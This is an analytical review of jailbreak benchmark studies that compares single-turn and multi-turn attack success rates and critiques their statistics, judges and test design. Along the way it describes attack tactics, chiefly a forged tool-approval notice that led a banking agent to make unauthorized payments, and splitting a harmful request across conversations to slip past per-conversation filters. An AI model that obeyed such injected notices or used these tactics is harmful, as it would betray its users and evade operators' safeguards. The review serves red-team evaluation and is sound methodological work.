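The current version of *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025), from November 2025, reports that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on up to 95% of requests within six turns, and that this was a 24% gain over single-turn attacks. In July, the researchers had described the gap between 35% and 86% as 51%, which means percentage points. If the 24% is also in points and applies to the same model, the single-turn rate was 71%, about twice the earlier figure. Six single-turn attempts per request would then succeed on anywhere from 71% of requests, if repeats add no successes, to 99.9%, if attempts are independent. The newer gap is smaller, but extra attempts alone could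 still explain it.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that multi-turn attacks consistently did better than single-turn ones. Their design nearly guarantees this result, because a one-turn run is the first step of a six-turn run and a success at any turn counts. The main exception comes from the attacking program's memory, which stores techniques from successful attacks and reuses them on later requests. A fair single-turn run therefore has to start with the same stored techniques as the multi-turn run. Without this memory, the six-turn success rate on Llama fell from 95% to 89%.

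It is also unclear whether the target received the earlier turns. The published algorithm passes only the newest message to the target. If that is accurate, the attack is an example of the adapted arm, and none of the gap comes from conversation history. But in the sample dialogue, the second message refers to a list in the target's first answer, which makes sense only if the target had that answer in its context.

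The scoring rule could widen the gap further. A language model rates how convincing and how specific each reply is, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and a reply that isn't a refusal earns another 5 points. The program divides the total by 15 and counts anything above 0.5 as a jailbreak. A refusal rated 4 on both scales therefore gets 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53, and counts as a success. In a six-turn attack, this error can occur on any of the six turns, and the first occurrence ends the attack.

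### How much repetition adds in practice

Song and colleagues measured the effect of extra attempts for *MultiBreak*, their May 2026 collection of scripted multi-turn attacks. They ran each script in that collection and four older ones up to ten times and reported the share that worked at least once. They repeated whole conversations instead of single messages. Two of the older collections, CoSafe and RedQueen, had similar success rates with one try on GPT-4.1-mini under the same judge.

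| Collection | One try | Five tries, measured | Five tries if every script had the same chance (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 55.2% | 64.0% | 98.2% |
| RedQueen | 58.2% | 87.5% | 98.7% |

The gap between CoSafe and RedQueen grew from 3 points after one try to 23.5 points after five. Most CoSafe scripts apparently either worked on the first try or kept failing, while many RedQueen scripts succeeded only some of the time. Estimating the five-try success rate from the one-try rate would have given a figure 34 points too high for CoSafe and 11 points too high for RedQueen, so testers have to run the repeated arm rather than calculate its result with a formula.

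### A comparison that starts with the winners

Song and colleagues also compared their multi-turn scripts with single-turn messages that a separate attack program, ADV-LLM, wrote for the same requests. The scripts had the higher success rate, and their lead grew with the number of turns. Song and colleagues concluded that adding turns makes attacks more effective.

The way they built the collection favours the multi-turn scripts. They tested each new script on four open-weight models and kept it if it stayed close to the original request and at least 75% of the verdicts, across all combinations of model and judge, were successes. They could also rewrite a borderline script and keep it if the new version passed. The comparison is therefore between multi-turn attacks that had already worked and single-turn messages from ADV-LLM that had not gone through the same screening. Llama Guard and GPT-4o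 mini, two of the screening judges, also judged the main test.

A separate problem is that the lead may grow with the number of turns because of how the scripts were grouped. Song and colleagues describe them as grouped by the number of turns "required for a successful jailbreak", which would produce a growing lead even if turns had no effect.

To see why, take 500 easy requests that succeed on half of all tries and 500 hard ones that succeed on a tenth, with no history and no adaptation. Sort them by the try on which they first succeeded:

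| First success | Expected easy requests | Expected hard requests | Rate with one new message | Gap to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second try | 125 | 45 | 39% | 61 points |
| Sixth try | 8 | 30 | 18% | 82 points |

Every request in both groups eventually succeeded, so the "multi-turn" rate is 100% by construction. The gap grows by 21 points only because hard requests take longer to succeed, so they make up more of the later group.

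The actual bias is probably smaller than in this example. According to the paper's appendix, the program randomly picked three lengths between two and six turns for each request and told the attacker to write a script of each length. A six-turn script might therefore have worked in three turns. Random lengths remove the direct link between difficulty and turns, but screening out failed scripts can partly restore it. If longer scripts pass more often on hard requests, the six-turn group will contain more hard requests, and single-turn attacks will do worse on them. Turns would have a real effect, but the growing gap would exaggerate it. Keeping the failed scripts and comparing all scripts of each assigned length would remove this problem.

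Song and colleagues also found increases of up to 44.8% with six-turn scripts in the five categories where single-turn attacks had done worst. Choosing categories for their low single-turn rates makes a large increase more likely, because some of those rates will have been low by chance.

A smaller check in the appendix gives a better idea of what turns add. Song and colleagues had their trained attackers write scripts for 50 new requests, chosen to be unlike the existing ones, apparently without screening the results for success.

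| Target | Original request, one turn | Scripts of 2–6 turns | Scripts of 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Scripts of two to six turns had success rates about 3 to 13 points higher than the original requests. Going beyond six turns raised the rate by another 1 or 2 points on two targets and lowered it by 6 on Llama. On the same three targets, the scripts in the finished collection had one-try success rates of 27% to 83%, depending on the target and judge. Screening probably explains some of that difference, but the new requests were also unfamiliar to the attackers.

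Even these smaller gaps don't isolate the effect of turns, because the one-turn column reports results for the original requests with no new disguise. A fair single-turn test would let the same attackers disguise each request in one message. With 50 requests, a rate of 8% is also only four successes.

### One kind of attack behind the whole increase

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) avoided the problem of unreliable judges by counting payments. In a public contest in 2026, people competed for prizes by trying to get an AI agent in a simulated bank to make payments that its policy did not allow. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 models. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment, which the software could read directly from the record of completed transfers.

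Uchibeke replayed each attack in two ways, once with only the attacker's final message and once with all of the attacker's messages in order. The table covers the three policy levels that allowed payments to only some recipients, with no separate check on the agent's transfers.

| Kind of attack | Final message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| JSON injection (text that imitates structured data) | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
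| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Six other kinds combined (arithmetic) | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

In total, unauthorised payments rose from 10 in 39,324 replays to 130 in 37,518, a nearly fourteenfold increase in the rate. Without JSON injection, they rose only from 9 in 37,140 to 18 in 35,335 (calculated). That rate still roughly doubled, but only to about one in 2,000, and the counts are small.

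Almost all of the increase came from one trick, a forged notice that the agent's verification tool had approved the recipient. The notice appeared in 103 attempts from just eight contest sessions. In the full-sequence replays, these attempts led seven of the 14 models to make 111 of the 130 unauthorised payments. Uchibeke doesn't generalise from one payment system to all multi-turn attacks, but recommends reporting results by technique because a few similar attacks can produce an overall increase.

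Comparing the two kinds of replay doesn't fully isolate the effect of history, because the full sequence also gives the agent more text and more occasions to make a payment. The extra occasions alone probably weren't enough to produce the gain, since the other attacks had them too and gained little.

The final-message replay may also have removed the forged notice from many of the attacks. Uchibeke lists 532 final-message replays for the forged-notice group, which equals 38 attacks on each of 14 models. This suggests that only 38 of the 103 attempts had the forged notice in their last message. For the other 65, the single-turn version would have contained the payment request without the notice meant to justify it. A fairer control would put the forged notice and the payment request in the same message.

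### The same material in one message

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that successful multi-turn jailbreaks often worked as well or better when condensed into a single message. Its method, M2S, keeps the attacker's messages and leaves out the target's replies, so it tests whether those replies were necessary.

M2S condenses multi-turn conversations from human testers, published by Scale Labs, into single prompts. Its combined score uses the best result from three condensed versions of each conversation, while the original conversation was run once and judged only on its last reply. The condensed attacks therefore get three attempts to the original's one, whereas multi-turn attacks usually get more attempts than single-turn ones. Comparing each condensed version separately with the original would be fairer.

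*David vs. Goliath* (2026) also found little difference between multi-turn and single-turn attacks when it trained a language model to jailbreak another AI agent. One version of the attacker could send up to three messages, while the other could send only one but had a larger token budget. On the hardest tasks, the multi-turn attacker's success rate peaked at 77.4% during training and the single-turn attacker's at 73.1%. The single-turn attacker didn't need the larger budget, since both learned to write prompts of about 70 tokens.

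The three-turn attacker also had more attempts, so its lead of only 4.3 points suggests that conversation history had little effect in this setting. But the comparison uses only the best point from each of two training runs. The attackers also learned to look for one short message that worked immediately, so they may have had little to gain from a conversation.

### What repetition cannot replace

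These results mostly suggest that extra attempts and better wording explain more of the multi-turn advantage than one would assume from the published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates, but they don't rule out a real effect of conversation history. Some attacks spread their purpose over several messages so that no single message reveals it. For example, nothing in the film attacker's questions about suspects, alibis or the sequel would trigger a filter that checks one message at a time.

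Repeating any one of them wouldn't help her either. If a message has no chance of producing the murderer's name, its best-of-K rate is zero for every K. The conversation works because she can combine the target's answers.

A condensed prompt isn't a full substitute for the conversation. It puts all the questions side by side, so a filter might detect what they have in common. The attacker would also have to write every question before seeing any answers, but her last two depend on which suspects have an alibi. M2S used finished conversations, in which someone had already worked out which questions to ask.

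In the adapted arm, however, the attacker can carry answers from one conversation to the next. She can ask for the suspects in one, name them in another to ask who has an alibi, and name the last two in a third to ask about the sequel. If this works as well as a single conversation, the danger comes from splitting the request, not from the target's memory. A safeguard would then miss the attack if it checked each conversation separately, but might catch it if it connected a user's conversations.

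Testers can use the four-arm test to look for a history effect in individual requests. If history matters, some requests should fail in the adapted arm however large K is, but succeed in the conversation arm. Testers should rerun both arms on any such requests with new attempts, because some will have shown this pattern by chance.

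## What the paired studies of 2025 and 2026 found

Two studies by Cisco report some of the largest published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates. The first tested eight open-weight models and the second tested 15 commercial ones. Both studies ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on every model, but neither included the repeated or adapted arm needed to separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of conversation history.

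Cisco sells AI Defense, a security product for companies that use AI. It ran the first study with part of that product, and in its report it advises organisations to adopt AI security tools. Cisco also says that the second study will inform AI Defense. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, November 2026) announced that the product would include a model from Anthropic, one of the companies whose models Cisco had tested. High multi-turn rates help Cisco to sell the product, so the study designs deserve a close look, although these interests don't make the rates wrong.

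### Eight open-weight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) used a single-turn test that sent each model 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private database and scored one reply to each. For the multi-turn test, the researchers defined 96 requests on topics including data theft and misinformation, and pursued each with the five common strategies, including gradual escalation and reframing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages and judged whether each conversation had achieved its goal. Conversations averaged five to ten turns.

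| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points | Ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.81 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.32 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.48 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.58 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.85 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.94 | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.32 | 6.2 |
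| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.53 | 1.7 |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 51.10 (arithmetic) | 4.9 |

Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the ratios in the table run from 1.7 to 8.5. Ratios also exaggerate the change for models with low single-turn success rates. Phi-4 has the highest ratio but the fifth-largest gap in percentage points.

It is unclear how many attempts the multi-turn rates are based on. Trying five strategies on 96 requests takes 480 conversations per model, yet the paper reports 499 "across all models". Divided among eight models, that would be about 62 each, and no whole number of successes out of 62 gives Mistral's 92.78% (57 would give 91.9% and 58 would give 93.5%). Close to 480 attempts per model would fit the published rates if a few runs failed. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points with 480 independent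 attempts and about 12 points with 62.

GPT-3.5 Turbo could have lowered the success rates as an attacker and raised them as a judge. It was probably a weaker model than most of its targets, and Panfilov and colleagues found that success drops sharply when the target is the more capable model. As a judge, it scored attacks it had written itself, and the paper gives no error rates for its scoring. Chang and colleagues consider the double role a source of objectivity, but they also warn that the results may include false positives and false negatives. They name GPT-3.5 Turbo as the scorer only for the conversations, so a different judge may have scored the single-turn replies.

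Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the developers' priorities. Google emphasises safety in its documentation for Gemma, while Meta expects developers who build on Llama to add safeguards. The researchers based this explanation on the companies' technical reports and did not test it. Gemma is also by far the smallest model in the table, with about a billion parameters, so some attacks may have failed because it wasn't capable enough to give the attacker what he wanted. Its single-turn attack success rate is above the average for the eight models, which is hard to reconcile with unusually strong safeguards.

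### Fifteen commercial models

Conley and Chang published the second study in May 2026. They analysed Cisco's stored test results for 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%.

The table shows nine of the 15 models. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), and Nova Lite's was calculated from its multi-turn rate and the published gap.

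| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
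| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite had single-turn rates only a tenth of a point apart. In the multi-turn test, Grok had the highest rate of the 15 models and Nova 2 Lite the lowest. A buyer who had only the single-turn results would have considered the two models equally safe.

The other six models had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 43.47%. The average over all 15 was 27.5%, but the median works out to only 16.2%, because Grok and Gemini 3 Pro had much higher rates than the rest and raised the average.

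Some coverage overlooked the models whose rates fell. SiliconANGLE wrote at the start of its article that success rates "climb sharply across every model", although it later reported Nova 2 Lite's drop from 34.1% to 7.9%.

### The strategy matters less than the model

Across the 15 commercial models, the success rate ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. The gap between the most and least vulnerable models was much larger, at 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points depending on the strategy. Conley and Chang conclude that the choice of strategy modestly affects the average rate, while success rates under each strategy vary widely between models.

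Comparing those two spreads exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the first is between averages, which smooth out extreme results, and the second is between the two most extreme models. The first Cisco study allows a fairer comparison because it gives the rate for every model and strategy. The model still matters far more than the strategy in that comparison. The best and worst strategies were 4 to 15 points apart for any one model, while the most and least vulnerable models were 57 to 73 points apart for any one strategy (both ranges calculated from the published rates).

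The ranking of the strategies also varies between models. Role-play had the highest rate on the commercial models but the lowest arithmetic mean on the open-weight ones, at 61.7%. Among the open-weight models, reframing was the least successful strategy on Mistral, Llama and Qwen, which were jailbroken most often, and the most successful on Phi-4, GPT-OSS and Gemma. This may be because models that seldom refuse give an attacker few chances to reframe. A tester who used only one strategy could therefore rank similar models incorrectly.

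Conley and Chang's raw data include a sixth strategy, "artifact", which they left out of the comparison because it had too few attempts per model.

### What "paired" means in these studies

Cisco's studies pair the single-turn and multi-turn tests by model, not by request, so GPT-5.4 has one rate from each test. The single-turn prompts and the multi-turn attacks come from separate collections, and neither report says how many requests appear in both.

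The choice of requests could change the rates a great deal. In the multi-turn test of commercial models, success ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, counting only categories with at least 50 attacks. Rates were also high for forest exploitation (50.67%) and branded content (48.00%). In the single-turn test, rates were highest for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. If the two tests covered these subjects in different proportions, that would account for some of the gap between each model's single-turn and multi-turn rates.

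Cisco's researchers also selected prompts partly because they had worked before. Conley and Chang write that the team balanced breadth against "high-ASR adversarial prompts", and made some sensitive topics deliberately difficult. Selecting prompts this way would raise the rates in both tests, though not necessarily by the same amount. It may also affect some models more than others, because a prompt that worked on one model is likely to work on similar ones. The report does not name the models on which the prompts first succeeded. Conley and Chang accept that their rates describe this collection and don't estimate how often attacks succeed in real use.

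#### What counts as an attack

The trials also differ, since a single-turn trial is one prompt and a multi-turn trial is one "attack", with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Conley and Chang define an attack as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns. This seems to mean a complete attempt with one strategy, and they might group several of these into a conversation. The category data fit this reading, since most categories had five attacks per model and there were five main strategies. But they also say that the success labels are attached to "attacker-response records", which could mean single exchanges.

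The rates would mean different things under the two readings. If an attack is a complete attempt, about a quarter of attempts against GPT-5.4 succeeded. If it is one exchange, about a quarter of exchanges with GPT-5.4 succeeded, and the share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%. For Nova 2 Lite, that share would be between about 8% and 38% (7.89% × 4.8), assuming its conversations had the average number of attacks. The top of that range is above its single-turn rate of 34.05%, so whether its multi-turn rate is higher or lower than its single-turn rate could depend on the unit.

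#### Who judged the attacks

Conley and Chang used the success labels already stored with the results and did not recheck the outcomes. They leave the mix of automated and human review to Cisco's wider testing procedure, which the report doesn't describe in detail. Without error rates for each model and each kind of test, nobody can correct the published ASRs.

This matters most for the low rates. In the earlier example, a 5% false-alarm rate per reply produced a rate of 22.6% over five turns, which is close to GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate. False alarms are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's rate, because the same procedure gave a rate of only 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite, and the judge would have to make far more mistakes on GPT-5.4. But differences this large do occur between targets, as the two judges in Song and colleagues' test showed.

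Cloud providers' filters may also have affected the results. In their post launching Cisco's public ranking of models, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley say that Cisco tests models without added safeguards, but that some cloud services have built-in filters that customers can't switch off. If the same applies to the May study, some of its rates are for a model and a filter combined.

### Why the falling Nova rates are important

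Attacks on the three Nova models succeeded less often in Cisco's multi-turn test than in its single-turn test, which is the clearest evidence that the two tests differ in more than the number of turns. If the multi-turn test had used the same requests and opening messages, and had counted a success at any turn, its expected rate would have been at least as high as the single-turn rate.

Yet Nova Lite's rate fell by almost 35 points, which is far too much to be chance with 2,006 prompts in one test and roughly 466 attacks in the other (arithmetic). The tests must therefore have differed in at least one condition, whether the requests, the opening messages, the judging, or what counted as a trial.

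The opening messages could explain the Nova models' results. Many of Cisco's single-turn prompts used tricks that the five conversational strategies may not have included. Across all the models, prompts in Cisco's "Imposter AI" category succeeded 37.50% of the time, and prompts that imitate or exploit system instructions succeeded 27.69% of the time. If the Nova models were especially weak against such tricks, they would do badly in the single-turn test and better in conversations that didn't use them. The published text doesn't break these success rates down by model, so readers can't check this explanation.

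Whatever caused the 35-point drop also affected the other models' tests, where it might have lowered or raised the success rates. The 55-point increase for Gemini 3 Pro therefore combines any effect of multiple turns with the effects of different requests, wording and scoring, and it could overstate or understate the effect of the turns.

Extra tries could also account for some of the increases, because low success rates grow almost in proportion to the number of tries. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, from 2.74% in single-turn tests to 24.68% in multi-turn tests. Ten independent tries, each with a 2.74% chance of success, would succeed at least once 24.3% of the time. A ninefold increase can therefore occur without any special weakness in long conversations. Extra tries may not explain this increase, though, since the report gives no turn limit and the two tests used different requests.

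Conley and Chang fairly describe their analysis as "comparative rather than causal", but their title's claim that models "collapse under iterative pressure" is stronger than their design can support.

### What the studies do establish

The models rank differently in the two tests, whatever the cause. Cisco considers both tests relevant to security. The order changed less among the open-weight models. Mistral, for example, was the most vulnerable in both tests. Gemma was the clearest exception, with the fifth-lowest attack success rate in the single-turn test and the lowest in the multi-turn test.

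But the turns may not be why the order differed. Two single-turn tests with different prompts might also produce different orders. Cisco didn't run a second single-turn test, so readers can't tell whether moving to conversations changed the order more than changing the prompts would have.

The results also show that a low single-turn rate does not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were about half a percentage point apart in the single-turn test and 13.5 points apart in the multi-turn test. One real exception is enough to show this, and judging errors would have to be unusually lopsided to account for every exception.

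The reverse is also true, though it gets less attention. On Nova Micro, Cisco's single messages worked more than twice as often as its multi-turn attacks, so an attacker who had both collections would have had good reason to begin with the single messages. This result counts against Chang's statement to Help Net Security that single-turn scores show how a model performs "in scenarios that attackers don't use".

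### Other studies since May 2026

No independent group seems to have repeated Cisco's two tests on the same 15 models. Several later studies address parts of the question, and they support the claim about guarantees better than they support any particular gap size.

*MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, measured how often a model's reply was unsafe at each of four turns. The first two columns of rates are for two targets that faced the same attacker.

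| Turn | GPT-4.1-mini, attacked by GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacked by GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacked by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8% | 31.8% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 28.3% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 10.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 78.8% | 4.1% | 33.7% |

The two targets' rates were 3 points apart at the first turn and almost 75 points apart at the fourth. This is stronger evidence than Cisco's that models that reply similarly at first can behave very differently later, because both rates come from the same conversations. At the second turn, 238 of the attacker's 466 messages to GPT-4.1-mini only restated the request in general terms, and they still drew unsafe replies.

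The falling rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests another way a multi-turn rate can be lower than a single-turn one. These are rates for each turn, so a conversation that succeeded at the first turn and failed at the fourth counts as a failure in the last row. A tester who counted only the final reply would report 4.1%, while one who counted a success at any turn in the same conversations would report at least 31.8%. If Cisco's labels apply to single exchanges, the same effect could explain part of the fall for the Nova models.

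Cisco, by contrast, found a higher rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in multi-turn tests. Its multi-turn rate was 12.97%, while the single-turn rates for all the Claude models were between 2.19% and 3.64%. The rate rose with conversation in one study and fell from turn to turn in the other, so neither direction is a fixed property of the model. The rate also depends on the attacker. In the last column, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacked itself, the rate rose at the second turn and then dropped, but by the fourth turn the attacker was refusing to attack in 54% of conversations. The last two figures in that column are therefore weak evidence of how well the target resists attack.

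Single-turn and multi-turn tests of open-weight models also give different results. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six models with between 14 and 35 billion parameters. Four of them had no single-turn successes, but their multi-turn success rates ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%, so a single-turn rate of zero did not predict the multi-turn rate. As in Cisco's studies, the two tests used different prompts, so the increases can't be attributed to the extra turns alone.

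Uchibeke came closest to a true pairing by replaying the same human attacks with and without their earlier messages. His 14 targets included newer models than Cisco's, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Nearly all the increase came from one forged notice, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakness in conversations. But his attackers wanted unauthorised payments, not harmful text, so his results don't contradict Cisco's. His company develops the payment check he was testing, so he too has a commercial interest.

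### Newer models

The companies that made most of Cisco's 15 models have since released successors, but tests of those successors use different measures. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, covers attacks that seek help with chemical, biological or cyber weapons. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This split between companies matches Cisco's multi-turn results, in which Grok and Gemini models had the highest attack success rates. The match only weakly supports Cisco's ranking, and doesn't support the size of the gaps in it, because FAR.AI's results cover one model per company and give a price instead of a success rate.

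*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) checked every apparent success, a step that Cisco left out. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each one, and an attack counted only if at least four of them agreed. The strongest attack, a search through branching versions of a prompt, succeeded on 8.8% of requests for Fable 5.1, 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. These rates are lower than the 11.16% and 16.20% that Cisco found for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but they don't establish an improvement, because the attacks and requests were different and the standard for success was probably stricter.

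The study also shows that a single success rate can obscure why a model resists attacks. Fable 5 had a lower rate than Opus 4.8 mainly because it replied to fewer attempts, 56.1% against 91.0%. Among the prompts each model answered, the same attack succeeded at nearly equal rates, 9.7% and 10.1%.

Cisco adds newer models to its public leaderboard, where each model's overall score is the average of its resistance in the two tests. If we apply that formula to the rates from May, Gemini 3 Pro scores 54.3 and Nova Lite 53.8. Gemini was much weaker in conversations and Nova Lite against single messages, so a company choosing between them needs the two rates separately.

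## Comparing commercial and open-weight models

In the multi-turn tests from Cisco's two studies, attacks succeeded an average of 64.21% of the time against the eight open-weight models and 27.5% against the 15 commercial ones (arithmetic means, counting each model equally). This difference doesn't by itself show that keeping a model's weights private more than halves the risk of a jailbreak.

The single-turn tests in the same two studies gave the opposite result. The average attack success rate was 13.11% for the open-weight models and at least 17.5% for the commercial models (calculated from ten models' rates, with the study's lowest rate used for the other five). The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that neither comparison measures the effect of openness.

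### What else changed between the studies

The two studies also differ in most of the things a tester can choose.

| | Open-weight study | Commercial study |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| Single-turn prompts per model | 1,024 | 2,006, chosen partly for high success rates |
| Multi-turn test | 96 requests, five strategies | 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations |
| Multi-turn judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Cisco's stored success labels |
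| Models | One from each of eight companies | Fifteen from five companies |
| Size | One billion parameters to hundreds of billions | Undisclosed |
| Access | Provider APIs or local copies | Provider APIs |

The models also come from different generations. Mistral Large-2, which had the highest multi-turn rate in the first study, was released in July 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026. Some of the gap may reflect progress in safety training over those 19 months.

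The commercial average also depends on how many models from each company were included. Five of the 15 were Claude models, all with multi-turn rates between 11% and 17%. If each company is weighted equally, the commercial average rises to 38.7%, and the gap between commercial and open-weight models shrinks from 36.7 to 25.5 percentage points (our calculation).

Both studies tested models from OpenAI and Google, and the two companies' results conflict. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b had a multi-turn attack success rate of 39.66%, higher than the rate for any of its four commercial models. Google's open-weight Gemma had a rate of 25.86%, compared with 73.35% for its commercial Gemini 3 Pro.

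Changing the test alone can produce a gap this large. In *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, D'Angelo reported a 78.5% success rate for a multi-turn attack called Hydra on GPT-5.2, after a test of about 30 minutes in December 2025. Cisco's multi-turn rate for the same model was 23.50%. This 55-point difference is larger than the gap between Cisco's open-weight and commercial averages.

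### Weights, API or finished product

A tester can attack a model at three levels. The lowest is the bare weights, which she runs on her own machine with nothing between her messages and the model. The next is a provider's API, where the provider may run filters she can't see. The highest is a finished product such as ChatGPT, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the conversation), more filters and account rules.

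Open-weight models can also appear at all three levels, since a company can download one and build a product around it. Comparing bare open weights with a finished commercial product therefore mixes the difference in the models' resistance with the effect of the product's safeguards.

Conley and Chang say their results describe base-model behaviour, not products with system prompts or content filters. But cloud providers' built-in filters may put a few of the 15 rates at the second level. The open-weight study has a similar problem, because Chang and colleagues tested some models through APIs and others as local copies without knowing what safeguards, if any, were already in place.

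Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for the model both through the API and on claude.ai, the company's consumer product. The model facilitated harm in 3.66% of replies to single harmful requests through the API with no system prompt, and in 1.46% on claude.ai (both converted from harmless-response rates). In multi-turn child-safety tests, it behaved inappropriately in 14% of conversations through the API and 1% on claude.ai. Opus 5 had the worst result of five Claude models through the API and the best of four on claude.ai, though the margins of error overlap.

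Anthropic credits the system prompt for the lower failure rates on claude.ai, but the two settings also differ in their use of "thinking", in which the model reasons before it answers. Thinking is always on in claude.ai, while the API results pool runs with and without it. If half the API runs used thinking and failed 1.46% of the time, a failure rate of 5.86% in the other half would explain the whole single-turn gap without any effect from the system prompt. For child safety, the runs without thinking would have to fail 27% of the time, which is less plausible. Neither setting includes the real-time filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in production, so even the claude.ai results don't measure the full product.

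The account used for testing can also affect the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account might trigger that flag partway through. Her later attacks would then face a stricter model than her earlier ones, so the order in which she ran them would affect their ranking.

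### Blocks, errors and cut-off replies

A commercial service can return responses that a downloaded model never does, such as a filter's notice in place of an answer. How to count such responses depends on whether the attack success rate should describe the service or the model inside it.

| What happened | Rate for the service | Rate for the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocked the message or the reply | Failed attack | Missing |
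| The connection timed out | Send it again | Send it again |
| A filter cut the reply short | Judge what the attacker received | Missing, unless that part already succeeds |
| The reply hit the tester's length limit | Repeat with a higher limit | Repeat with a higher limit |
| The provider suspended the account | Failed attack, including the attempts left in the budget | Missing |

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to a service. A filter blocks 300, another 50 time out even after retries, and 65 of the remaining 650 succeed. Excluding the time-outs, the attack success rate for the service is 65 out of 950, or 6.8%. Counting the time-outs as failed attacks would lower the rate to 6.5% and make an unreliable service look safer.

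Of the attacks that reached the model, 10% succeeded, but the bare model's rate could be lower or higher because nobody knows how it would have responded to the 300 blocked messages. Its rate would be 6.8% if none of them had worked and 16.3% if 30% had. A tester without access to the unfiltered model can report the 10% only as a rate for messages that passed the filter.

The log needs a separate code for each way an answer can fail to arrive, so that readers can tell these possibilities apart. For example, Artificial Analysis's safety index separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model.

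### Settings that change the rate

Customers can use Grok 4.1 Fast, a commercial model, with or without reasoning, and this setting had the largest effect of any in Cisco's data. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time without reasoning and 43.47% with it. The single-turn rate fell much less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. The 44.83-point drop in the multi-turn rate is too large to be due to chance, given roughly 466 multi-turn attacks on each version.

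This one setting changed the rate by more than the difference between the open-weight and commercial averages. Conley and Chang want providers to document how settings such as reasoning mode, temperature and filtering level affect safety. They did not test why reasoning helped. The extra steps may have helped the model detect where a conversation was heading, but the result from one model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning would protect others too. Testers should therefore report each mode separately, as Cisco did, and avoid comparing one company's reasoning model with another company's faster version.

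Temperature affects comparisons mainly when the attacker can retry. At a temperature of zero, a model should give nearly the same reply every time, so repeating a failed prompt should rarely succeed. If a tester runs open-weight models at zero and commercial models at a higher default, the open-weight models will look more resistant in best-of-K results even if the two groups are equally resistant.

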